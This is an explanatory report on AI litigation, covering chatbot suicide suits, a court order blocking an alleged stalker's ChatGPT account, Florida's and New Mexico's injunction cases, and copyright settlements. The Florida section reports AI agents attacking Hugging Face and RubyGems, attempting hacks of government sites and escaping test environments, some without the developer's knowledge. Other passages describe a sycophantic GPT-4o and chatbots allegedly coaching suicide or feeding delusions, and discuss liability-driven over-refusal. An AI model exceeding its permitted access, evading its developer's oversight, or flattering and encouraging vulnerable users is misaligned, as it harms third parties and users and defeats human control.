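Adam Raine, a California high school student, died in April 2025 at 16. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him to kill himself. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they said the company had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. Proving this would help show that a safer design was practical.

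OpenAI denied in November that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the complaint quoted his chats selectively.

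Earlier suicidal thoughts alone would not defeat the claim, because in California a defect must be a substantial factor in the harm but need not be the only one. The 100 referrals could help either side, since they show that ChatGPT offered help but also that it continued the conversation after repeatedly detecting the danger.

A death that follows conversations with a chatbot proves little about whether the chatbot contributed to it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In a group that large, some people will die whether or not the chatbot makes things worse, but even a small failure rate could harm many people. A jury would therefore have to look closely at what Adam and ChatGPT wrote to each other.

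The Raines' case has moved slowly. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined it with 11 others for joint management in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. Murphy paused all 12 cases until a new judge took over, and barred motions over evidence and further challenges to the complaints until then. Joint management should prevent contradictory rulings, but the Raines lost the head start they had from suing early.

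Tech Justice Law filed four more suits in October and expected them to join the existing group of suits, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Florida and eight other states have also sued OpenAI. The Raine case had no publicly reported trial date or ruling on the merits by then.

A federal court may rule on some of the same questions sooner. Courthouse News reported in April that Judge Richard Seeborg had refused to pause a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his 83-year-old mother. The estate says ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI had argued that the suit was too similar to one in state court.

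### A timeline of suits and safeguards

| Date | Courts and government | Products |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI announces stronger filters for minors and a pop-up with a suicide hotline |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI introduces a separate model for teenagers |
| April 2025 | – | OpenAI withdraws an update that made its GPT-4o model too flattering |
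| May 21, 2025 | Conway lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | – |
| August 7, 2025 | – | OpenAI replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, then restores it for paying users after complaints |
| August 26, 2025 | The Raines sue | OpenAI says parental controls are coming |
| September 11, 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) questions seven companies about chatbots and children | – |
| September 16, 2025 | Garcia and Adam's father testify to the Senate | OpenAI says it will estimate users' ages |
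| September 29, 2025 | – | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| October 13, 2025 | California's governor signs a law on companion chatbots | – |
| October 29, 2025 | – | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25 |
| January 2026 | California's law takes effect; Garcia settles | OpenAI starts rolling out age prediction |
| February 2026 | Murphy combines the OpenAI cases | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
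| April 13, 2026 | A judge orders OpenAI to keep one user's account blocked | – |
| May 7, 2026 | – | OpenAI introduces Trusted Contact |

Parental controls let a parent link accounts with a teenager, set quiet hours and turn off features such as memory. Age prediction uses signals such as the times of day when someone is active to estimate whether they are under 18. ChatGPT applies stricter content rules to users it identifies as under 18, and adults misidentified this way can restore full access by proving their age. Trusted Contact, an optional feature, lets adult users name a friend or relative for OpenAI to notify if the user may be in serious danger of self-harm.

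### How much the lawsuits explain

Parental controls are the best evidence that a lawsuit influenced safeguards. OpenAI promised them on the day the Raines sued, and a week later said they would arrive within a month. At that point, the FTC had not yet sent its questions, and California's bill was still in the legislature. OpenAI's post referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" of people who had used ChatGPT during a crisis.

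The *New York Times* published a long article about Adam's death the same day, so nobody can separate the effect of the suit from the effect of the press coverage. OpenAI had also taken steps to address the problem before the suit, withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o and, in early August, adding reminders to take breaks.

OpenAI said in its November statement that it would keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". This is weak evidence, because a defendant has good reasons to say so. In California, a plaintiff generally cannot use a later safety improvement to prove negligence but can use it in a strict-liability case. The Raines brought both kinds of claim, so if OpenAI said their suit had led it to add a safeguard, their lawyers could quote the statement to a jury.

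Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat has several possible causes. The company announced it a year after Garcia sued and five months after Conway's ruling, but only seven weeks after the FTC's questions and 16 days after California's governor signed the new law. The day before, two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The company attributed its decision to news reports and questions from regulators and did not mention the lawsuits.

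California's law requires much less than the ban, so it does not explain the ban by itself. Companies must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break and that they are talking to an AI. The law also lets injured users sue. The settlement cannot explain the ban either, unless the two sides had privately agreed on it months earlier.

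The lawsuits probably contributed indirectly. Much of the news coverage and some of the political pressure began with Garcia's complaint, an example of the disclosure channel. Garcia (2025) told the senators in September that the chatbots' memory captured "a psychiatric profile of our kids". The Senate would probably not have invited her without the suit. Conway's ruling also meant that any teenager on the app could sue and a court might allow the claims, which was a strong reason to act even without new laws. But I can't tell how much each of these mattered.

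The withdrawal of GPT-4o is the hardest change to attribute to lawsuits, although several of them blamed that model. OpenAI had first tried to replace it before the Raines sued. When the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Companies often retire old models, and keeping this one available would have cost money. The suits may have made OpenAI less willing to keep it for the users who loved it.

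### The order to block one account

In April 2026 a court did order OpenAI to limit access to ChatGPT, but only for one man.

A San Francisco woman, suing as Jane Doe, said her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her and sent them to her family and colleagues. OpenAI's automated system had flagged his account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and shut it down, but a human reviewer restored it the next day. Doe later reported him to OpenAI. She said the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing. Police arrested him in January on four felony charges, including communicating a bomb threat. A court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him, but later ordered his release because the state had failed to transfer him to a mental health facility in time.

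OpenAI suspended his account on April 8, and Doe sued the next day. Her *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), a request for a temporary restraining order, asked the judge to bar him from every OpenAI product and make sure he had not opened new accounts. On April 13 Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a May 6 hearing and give Doe's lawyers the user's chat logs by April 17, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

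OpenAI had already blocked the man, but the order stopped it from restoring his access, which it had done the last time. The order also gave Doe the logs, which might show whether he had planned to hurt her. Nobody else's access changed, and OpenAI did not have to alter its model or how it reviews flagged accounts. A narrow order like this is easy to obey and easy for a judge to check, but it depends on a victim who knows about the danger and can get to court.

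OpenAI objected that a total ban would be too broad because the man might also use ChatGPT to look up ordinary information. It cited a 2017 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. In *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh worried that the man was not a party to the case and had no chance to defend his own right to speak. Volokh wrote that OpenAI may choose to drop a customer, but a judge's order to do so raises First Amendment concerns. Because of the emergency, a three-week cutoff without a hearing for the man is easier to defend than a permanent ban would be.

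### Over-restriction and the reply

Many people who accept that minors need protection still worry about how liability affects adults. A company that must pay for harm but earns little from being helpful may make its chatbot refuse too many requests. A novelist might be denied help with a dark scene, and someone with suicidal thoughts might get only a hotline number instead of a conversation. The free-speech group FIRE, which supported Character Technologies' attempt to appeal, says in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that civil liability, like regulation, can threaten First Amendment rights.

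A small calculation shows how this could happen. The numbers are invented. Suppose a company earns 50 cents a month from each user in some group, after costs. One user in 10 million each month has a successful claim for $10 million, so the expected liability is $1 per user per month:

$10,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = $1.

The company now loses 50 cents a month on each of these users. If they use the free version, it cannot raise their price without starting to charge them, so it may exclude them instead. Suppose each user gets $3 a month of value from the chatbot. Excluding them avoids $1 of harm but loses $3 of benefit to users and 50 cents of profit. The company has no reason to count the $3, because it receives none of it.

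Now suppose a safeguard costs 10 cents per user per month and prevents 80% of the claims. Expected liability falls to 20 cents, so the company earns 20 cents per user and keeps serving them. Without liability, it would have earned 50 cents without the safeguard and had no financial reason to pay for it. The strongest reply to the objection is therefore that liability pushes companies toward exclusion mainly when they have no good safeguard, and also gives them a reason to invent one.

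Plaintiffs add that most of their design claims would not require a company to ban any topic. OpenAI could still let adults discuss suicide while checking ages, shortening a chatbot's memory or ending a conversation that had gone wrong. This is a fair point, but a company that fears a jury verdict may go further than the plaintiffs asked.

The evidence is mixed on whether these safeguards make chatbots worse for adults. Sam Altman wrote in October 2025 that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful to many people who had no such problems. He also said that OpenAI planned to relax the rules, especially for adults who verified their age. The harshest restriction so far, Character.AI's ban, applies only to minors, and adults can ignore Trusted Contact. Of the protections for teenagers, age prediction burdens adults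 the most, because some of them will have to submit a selfie or an identity document to regain the product they had before.

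## Florida v. OpenAI and New Mexico v. Meta: states ask judges to set safeguards

Florida has asked a judge to keep every minor in the state off ChatGPT, a broader order than the one in the Jane Doe case, which kept one man off it. The state also wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails. The judge had not ruled by mid-November 2026. New Mexico has already won a comparable order against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which limits how long minors can use its apps and restricts its chatbots. Meta is appealing.

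In both cases a judge, rather than the company or a legislature, would decide what the safeguard is. That only works if the order is specific enough for engineers to implement. New Mexico's order contains at least one rule that meets this standard, while Florida asks for guardrails but specifies almost nothing about them.

### Florida's complaint

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman in Highlands County on June 1, 2026. His *Complaint* (2026) mainly alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was neither.

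Florida's evidence includes ordinary OpenAI ads that showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business. The state objects that the ads never mentioned ChatGPT's mistakes, and it cites an international study in which AI chatbots made errors on about 45% of questions about the news. OpenAI can point out that ChatGPT has long displayed a notice under its text box saying that it can make mistakes.

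Florida alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT and that they can get an account by typing a false birth date. It says the chatbot's first-person pronouns and emotional language make it seem human. It also blames ChatGPT for suicides and for helping mass shooters. The state sued Altman personally, partly because he allegedly pushed through the release of GPT-4o without enough safety review.

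OpenAI responded to the claims about two shootings by saying its models had repeatedly encouraged the alleged gunmen to seek real-world support, according to a statement carried in Wise Sports Radio's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*.

Several of the ten counts, such as negligence and defective design, use the same theories as the families' lawsuits. The state can also use its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which covers three kinds of conduct:

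- A deceptive practice is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment.
- An unfair practice causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.
- An unconscionable practice is unfair both in its terms and in how the company got people to accept them.

The act allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and "willful" includes cases where the company should have known better. The total depends on what counts as one violation. If 20,000 children under 13 used ChatGPT and each child counted as one violation, the maximum would be $200 million. If each conversation counted as one, the maximum would be many times higher.

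Florida also asked for permanent orders requiring OpenAI to stop the unlawful practices, stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks, and get a parent's consent before collecting data from a child under 13. In its complaint, Florida did not ask the court to halt the development of models or exclude teenagers.

### A detour through federal court

OpenAI moved the case to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon in Fort Pierce. OpenAI argued that the case raised a federal question because one of Florida's counts relies on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the federal law on collecting data from children under 13. Florida replied on July 10 that it was suing only under state law and had cited COPPA to show what counts as unfair, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida also asked that OpenAI pay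 the state's legal costs from the move to federal court.

The federal court sent the case back to state court in September. *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the court found it had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a breach of federal law. The court also rejected "complete preemption", a rare doctrine under which a federal law takes over an area so fully that any claim there counts as federal.

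The ruling decided only which court would hear the case. OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides some of Florida's claims.

### The September motion

On September 28 Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, Florida's version of a preliminary injunction. He now wanted much more than he had in June. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, describes requests that the court:

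- stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails;
- bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT;
- stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other protections;
- stop it from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy;
- restrict ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its first-person language;
- stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged.

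Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* calls the guardrails "third-party", so OpenAI's own safety rules presumably would not be enough.

Florida changed its demands after a summer of incidents that all happened after it first sued. The motion cites the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, another on the RubyGems coding service, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an agent's access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal. Sutton (2026) notes in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* that some of these incidents happened without OpenAI's knowledge. This is Florida's best evidence for an outside check, since a company can't control an agent if it doesn't know what the agent is doing.

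Florida also argued that OpenAI's leaders had publicly endorsed such limits and had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". (In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can't steer toward the Sirens.) Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request if he "meant what he said about slowing down" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for emergency order to halt ChatGPT development*).

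The argument is stronger politically than legally. A chief executive can support a slowdown that binds every developer and still object to one that binds only his own company. Public statements might help show that OpenAI takes the danger seriously, but they are not consent to an injunction.

OpenAI did not immediately respond to Walker and Lotz's request for comment, and it does not seem to have publicly answered the motion in detail since. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026), an entry in a database of technology regulation, still listed the motion as "under deliberation" in mid-November. No product change has a documented link to the motion.

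### From misleading customers to a halt in development

Florida's test for a temporary injunction resembles the federal one, but courts there sometimes relax the irreparable harm requirement when a state agency is enforcing a statute.

Florida's main difficulty is that the remedy does not fit the alleged wrong. If OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT, a court would naturally order it to correct the claims, add a warning or change the feature. Training a new model in California does not mislead anyone in Florida. The fit was close in the Doe case. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that Doe accused OpenAI of giving a dangerous user his account back, and the judge ordered OpenAI not to do that again.

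Florida can try to close the gap with its allegation that OpenAI falsely claims to test its models adequately. An agent that escapes during a test is good evidence against that claim. Even then, the judge could order OpenAI only to stop making the claim.

The negligence and public nuisance counts are a better basis for a halt, because they concern dangerous conduct and not only what a company says about it. But the state would have to connect the danger to Florida. The incidents in its motion mostly involved computers elsewhere, and none required a member of the public to use ChatGPT.

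The June complaint is another obstacle. Judges hesitate to order a temporary measure when the plaintiff has not also requested a permanent one, so Uthmeier may have to amend the complaint.

### What is an approved guardrail, and who approves it?

Florida's rules of procedure, like the federal rules, require an injunction to be specific and don't allow it to rely on another document for the details. A judge would probably have to write the safety requirements into the order itself, rather than just tell OpenAI to follow a published standard.

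"Guardrail" could mean a filter that refuses requests about self-harm, a test for hacking ability, or a sealed computer network for experiments. Only the sealed network would have directly addressed the Hugging Face attack, but it would not help a lonely 14-year-old.

The term "new model" also needs a definition. Florida says OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April. Developers also adjust existing models between releases. If every adjustment counts as a new model, OpenAI might need approval to fix a dangerous fault, but a definition limited to major releases could let it make large changes without seeking approval by calling them updates.

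A judge could issue a narrower order. For example, it could bar OpenAI from testing a model's hacking ability on any internet-connected machine until an outside team had spent 30 days trying to break out of the test environment and reported the result to the court. Engineers would know what the order required, and the judge could tell whether they had complied.

Someone would still have to give the approval that the order requires. A private testing firm, a government institute or an expert appointed by the judge could do it, but each choice has problems. A firm that OpenAI pays has a reason to be lenient. Officials have a reason to refuse everything if they would be blamed for a disaster but get no credit for a useful model. The approval requirement would become a ban if nobody qualified agreed to do the job.

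OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which California and Delaware required the company to keep, can already halt a release. But the committee is part of OpenAI's nonprofit, so it probably wouldn't satisfy a state that wants third-party oversight.

### Development outside Florida

OpenAI is based in San Francisco, but Florida says its courts have power over the company because millions of Floridians use ChatGPT. That is probably enough for a dispute about what happens to those users. A court with power over a company can also order it to act in another state, but that doesn't settle whether Florida's consumer law covers model training in California. The complaint asked the court to stop OpenAI's practices "in the State of Florida".

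The US Constitution limits how far a state may burden interstate commerce. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. Florida can cite *Ross* to show that a state rule is not invalid merely because it changes how companies elsewhere operate.

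But the pork law applied to meat sold in California, and a farmer who sold only in Ohio could ignore it. A ban on developing models would bind OpenAI even if it never offered the new model to anyone in Florida. The state would have a stronger case if it asked that OpenAI not offer a new model in Florida until an independent party had checked it. Uthmeier would then have less influence over dangerous experiments, which can do damage before a model has any customers.

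Florida faces similar practical limits. It has about 7% of the US population, so if OpenAI had to choose, it would probably leave the state rather than stop its research. Floridians would lose ChatGPT while everyone else got the new models. Leaving might not end the dispute, though, because the court could still fine OpenAI for contempt and the state could try to collect.

If OpenAI did obey everywhere, its customers would either keep using its existing models, with their faults, or switch to rivals, which would face less price competition. The effect on safety would depend on whether OpenAI's guardrails improved more during the halt than its rivals' models advanced.

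### Free speech

A ban on minors raises the clearest First Amendment problem. The Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), a case about violent video games, that minors have significant free-speech rights and that a state can't restrict what they see just because it thinks the material is bad for them. A ban would block a child in danger, but also a 17-year-old who uses ChatGPT to study history.

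Florida has already defended age limits for social media in court. CCIA and NetChoice's *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Renewed Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) is part of the two technology trade groups' challenge to a Florida law that bars children under 14 from holding accounts on certain social media platforms and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. A federal judge blocked the law in June 2025, but an appeals court let Florida enforce it that November while the case continued. The appeals court's decision gives Uthmeier only limited help, because Florida's legislature passed the social media law, whereas he wants a judge to exclude everyone under 18 from ChatGPT without such a statute.

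An order about first-person language would directly control the chatbot's wording. Florida can reply that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, and that a product that pretends to have feelings misleads its customers. This reply works for a chatbot that tells a teenager it loves her, but less well for one that uses the word "I" in a recipe, because that probably deceives nobody.

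The other requests are easier to defend. A state may forbid false advertising, and a rule requiring test agents to stay inside a closed network regulates what software does to other people's computers.

### Is this a job for a judge?

OpenAI has argued before that courts should not rule on AI safety. In 2025 an attorney in Hawaii sued the company over its safety commitments, alleging an "imminent and potentially irreversible" risk to the state's residents. OpenAI invoked the political question doctrine, under which judges leave certain decisions to the elected branches, according to MLex's *OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). The plaintiff answered that states may regulate AI because the US Senate had removed a proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill.

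That answer shows that a state legislature may act, but not that a judge may act without the legislature. Judges also have disadvantages. They hear from two opposing sides and cannot run a public consultation, and if the technology changes, someone has to go back to court.

But judges often rule on technical matters with the help of experts, and they have supervised prisons and schools for years at a time. A consumer protection claim is also much more ordinary than the Hawaii suit. Courts routinely decide whether an advertisement misled people, but not how safe an unreleased model must be, so I expect a judge to be more comfortable with Florida's requests about advertising and children's data than with the one about development.

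### New Mexico's order against Meta

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of exposing children to sexual exploitation and other harm. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law, partly by misleading people about how safe its apps were, and set a penalty of $375 million. New Mexico's maximum penalty is $5,000 per violation, so the total implies at least 75,000 violations.

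A judge then decided the state's public nuisance claim. Associated Press' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that he likened the company's platforms to factories. A court can order a factory's owner to stop polluting the neighborhood and clean up the damage, even if the factory's product is legal. The comparison explains how the state could get safeguards as well as money.

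The August ruling reportedly requires Meta to pay $567 million, limit minors to 90 hours a month, restrict what its chatbots do with minors, show warnings and check ages. Both sums are one-off payments, and people generally don't pay to use Facebook or Instagram, so they give Meta little reason to change its prices. The limits on use could affect its business more, because Meta earns money by showing ads.

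The order applies to minors in New Mexico, a state of about two million people. Meta could fairly easily confine a time limit to that state, though it may be hard to tell whether teenagers who are near the border or disguise their location are in New Mexico.

The order also sets no deadline. A judge can punish a company for disobeying a clear command, but Meta can say for a long time that it is still building the system. The appeal gives it another reason to wait.

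Meta has a serious argument on appeal, because some courts refuse to extend public nuisance law to lawful products. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021, and threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson. New Mexico's courts don't have to follow Oklahoma's, but the factory comparison will probably get close attention. Florida would face the same objection, since its complaint includes a public nuisance count.

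If Meta adds safeguards, the ruling may not be the reason. Bernard and Hendrix mention a settlement between Meta and state attorneys general in August, the same month as the ruling. It is unclear how that settlement affects New Mexico's order.

### What engineers would have to build

| Requirement | What an engineer could build | What the wording must settle |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico: 90 hours a month | A timer that locks a minor's account | Whether time on different apps or accounts adds up |
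| New Mexico: age checks | A system that estimates or verifies age | How many errors are acceptable |
| New Mexico: warnings | A notice on the screen | Its text, and how often it appears |
| New Mexico: chatbot restrictions | Separate chatbot settings for minors | Which topics or behavior to block |
| Florida: data from under-13s | A parental consent step before collection | What proves that an adult is the parent |
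| Florida: no minors on ChatGPT | An age and location check at login | What to do with people who have no account |
| Florida: no prolonging of conversations | Fewer follow-up questions, or a time limit | Whether a useful question counts |
| Florida: independent guardrails on new models | Nothing specific | The guardrail, the approver and the models covered |

The 90-hour limit is the easiest to program and check. It allows about three hours a day, and an auditor could see from the records whether any known minor went over. But it wouldn't protect a child from a terrible experience in the first hour. The chatbot restrictions may prevent worse harm, but people can disagree about whether a conversation broke the rule.

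Every rule for minors also depends on the accuracy of the age check. Suppose a hypothetical service has 100,000 minors and 1 million adults in one state. Its system correctly identifies 90% of the minors but mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. It restricts 90,000 minors and 50,000 adults, so more than a third of the people it restricts are adults. If the company adjusts the system to restrict fewer adults, it will miss more minors.

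A federal law, COPPA, complicates this. It applies to services aimed at children and to companies that actually know they are collecting data from a child under 13. A general service that never asks about age can say it doesn't know, but once its age check identifies a 12-year-old, it needs a parent's consent to keep collecting the child's data. The check itself may require a photo or an identity document. COPPA also overrides inconsistent state rules, so a state judge can't freely write a different system for children's data.

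Florida avoided much of that problem by copying the federal rules. In its complaint, the state asks for written notice to parents, verifiable consent, a way for parents to review the data, a ban on requiring more data than an activity needs, and reasonable security. These are the most precise terms in the case, and many companies have built systems that do these things before.

Other states may soon ask for different safeguards. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced suits against OpenAI on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix found that the complaints share long identical passages and the same outside lawyers, but each state filed separately. Texas also sued in October, in its own state court, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. If one judge limited teenagers to 90 hours of use a month and another banned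 teenagers entirely, OpenAI could obey both by applying each rule only in that state. It could not obey conflicting orders about how to develop a model, because it develops each model once for everyone.

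## Copyright cases: licences, payments and removed features

Copyright owners who sue AI companies mostly want payment, or a say in how the companies use their work, rather than the safeguards that Florida and New Mexico are seeking. Some of their lawsuits have still affected users. The music generators Udio and Suno settled with record companies and then restricted downloads. In the *New York Times* case, OpenAI had to keep conversations that its users had deleted, although no court had found it at fault. Anthropic, however, paid authors and publishers $1.5 billion but did not have to change Claude.

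US copyright cases over AI training depend largely on fair use, the rule that lets people copy a work without permission for some purposes, such as criticism or research. If training is fair use, a developer that has bought a book can train a model on it without asking the author. If it isn't, the developer has to get a licence, leave the book out or risk paying damages.

### Anthropic's two libraries

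Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. According to Judge William Alsup's ruling of June 23, 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), the company downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate collections in 2021 and 2022, mainly Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. It planned to keep them forever and used some of them to train models.

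Anthropic later became wary of pirated books for legal reasons. In February 2024 it hired a former Google executive to find another source. He sent publishers "an email or two" about licences and then let the talks lapse. Instead, Anthropic bought millions of printed books, many of them used, and had contractors cut off the bindings and scan the pages.

A judge weighs four factors to decide whether copying is fair use. Alsup applied them separately to each kind of copy:

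| Factor | Copies used for training | Scans of purchased books | Pirated library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | For fair use | For | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount copied | For | For | Against |
| Effect on the market | For | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Alsup called training "exceedingly transformative" because the model used the books to learn statistical relationships between pieces of text. The writers who sued did not allege that Claude had ever given a user a copy of their work.

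The plaintiffs in Bartz v. Anthropic argued that AI would create a flood of competing books. Judge William Alsup replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well would also create competition, and that copyright law does not protect authors from such competition. The comparison is open to question because a class of schoolchildren can't produce thousands of books in a day.

The pirated library was different because Anthropic could have bought the books. Alsup saw no justification for taking them except the company's "pocketbook and convenience", and he ordered a trial on the piracy and the resulting damages.

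The ruling also gives developers a reason to filter their models' output, because stopping a chatbot from reciting a novel helps protect the developer's fair-use defense. Anthropic had put software between the model and its users to screen the output, and Alsup wrote that infringing output would have made this "a different case".

### The $1.5 billion settlement

US copyright law lets an owner claim a set sum for each work without proving a loss. The usual minimum is $750 and the maximum, for willful infringement, is $150,000. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval*, Anthropic said it was under "inordinate pressure" to settle because it might owe more than $1 trillion. That is roughly $150,000 for each of seven million copies.

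The settlement covered far fewer books, because a book needed a standard identification number and a timely copyright registration to qualify. That left 482,460 works. Statutory damages for them would have ranged from a usual minimum of about $362 million to a maximum of about $72 billion, so Anthropic paid a sum near the bottom of the range.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, approved the settlement on July 20, 2026, in her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The settlement pays about $3,000 per work before costs. Owners had filed claims for 91.3% of the works by April.

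The judge cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they requested to about $101.5 million. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), a post on a blog for authors, estimates a payment of $3,127 for each claimed work after costs. This is more than $3,000 because the money for unclaimed works goes to the other claimants. An author whose publishing contract is still in force usually splits the payment equally with the publisher.

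Several appeals followed, including one by two law firms that wanted a share of the fees (Law360, *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*). According to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the first payments were expected in the week of November 23, 2026, and would be about 70% of each award.

Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, along with any copies. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), it had 30 days from the final judgment to do this, except where the law required it to keep evidence. It could keep the scans of books it had bought.

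Anthropic did not have to delete any model. It stated in the agreement that neither collection was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. Alsup's ruling described training on parts of both, so Anthropic presumably never sold access to the models trained on them. The statement does not mention Books3, another pirated collection of about 197,000 books that Anthropic had downloaded. One author asked the court to order Anthropic to delete AI models and others wanted a licensing scheme, but Martínez-Olguín said such requests went beyond the settlement.

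The authors gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying and training. They and other owners can still sue over:

- anything Claude writes, including text it wrote before the settlement;
- anything Anthropic did after August 25, 2025;
- books that are not on the settlement's list;
- the 1,802 works whose owners opted out in time.

About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have already filed lawsuits, according to Writer Beware.

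The settlement does not give Anthropic a license to train on anyone's work. Anthropic may not need a license for books it buys if other judges agree with Judge Alsup's ruling on training, but the case settled before an appeals court could review that ruling.

Anthropic was looking for lawful sources of books six months before the authors sued, so fear of a lawsuit is a better explanation for its purchases than the lawsuit itself. This makes the purchases an example of anticipation. The main effect of the case was to make pirating cost Anthropic $3,000 a book, far more than buying used copies.

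### Fewer downloads at Udio and Suno

Udio and Suno turn a written prompt into a finished song. Universal, Sony and Warner, the three biggest record companies, sued them over the use of recordings to train their models. The record companies had a particular reason to care about downloads, because users can put downloaded songs on Spotify, where they compete with the companies' own.

Udio settled with Universal in October 2025 and stopped downloads immediately. Its chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, wrote in a blog post that "downloads from the platform will be unavailable", The Independent reported. The companies said songs made on the platform would stay "within a walled garden" while Udio moved to a new service, where users could remix songs with the artists' permission.

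Many users were furious. One accused Universal of taking away "our democratic download freedoms", and others vowed to cancel their subscriptions. "We know the pain it causes to you," Udio wrote on Reddit, according to AM 1460 The Answer's *AI song generator Udio offers brief window for downloads*. Udio gave users 48 hours to save the songs they had already made. According to The Decoder's *Udio's copyright deal with Universal Music frustrates users*, Sanchez also offered free credits but did not promise to change the policy. AM 1460 The Answer described an "apparent exodus" of paying users, but forum posts don't show how many left.

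Suno settled with Warner in November 2025. Warner's press release said that "downloading audio will require a paid account" and that paying users would have monthly limits, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits subscribers' downloads per month*. The details came in Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026), published on August 10:

| Plan | Downloads allowed from September 3, 2026 |
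|---|---|
| Free | 7 in total, for personal use only |
| Pro | 20 a month |
| Premier | 60 a month, with no limit for those who use Suno's production software |

The download limits also apply to songs users made earlier, though users can buy more downloads. Subscribers now have to use a download on a song before they can release or sell it. Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Suno's BMG licensing deal* called the limit "a toll" on getting Suno's songs onto streaming services. Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ* told customers who had already paid for a year of unlimited downloads that they could cancel.

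The settlement explains the download limits better than the reason Suno gave, because Warner had announced them as part of the settlement nine months earlier. Suno said the limits would make it harder for "bad actors to mass-export music", which may be one of its reasons, and did not mention the lawsuit. Free users got slightly more than Warner's release suggested, since Warner had said songs made on the free plan would not be downloadable at all.

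In September Suno also launched new models developed with Warner and two other music companies, BMG and Believe. Its chief product officer told Axios that they were faster and better (*Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, 2026). Suno had said it would retire all its older models at the launch, so users who preferred one would lose it.

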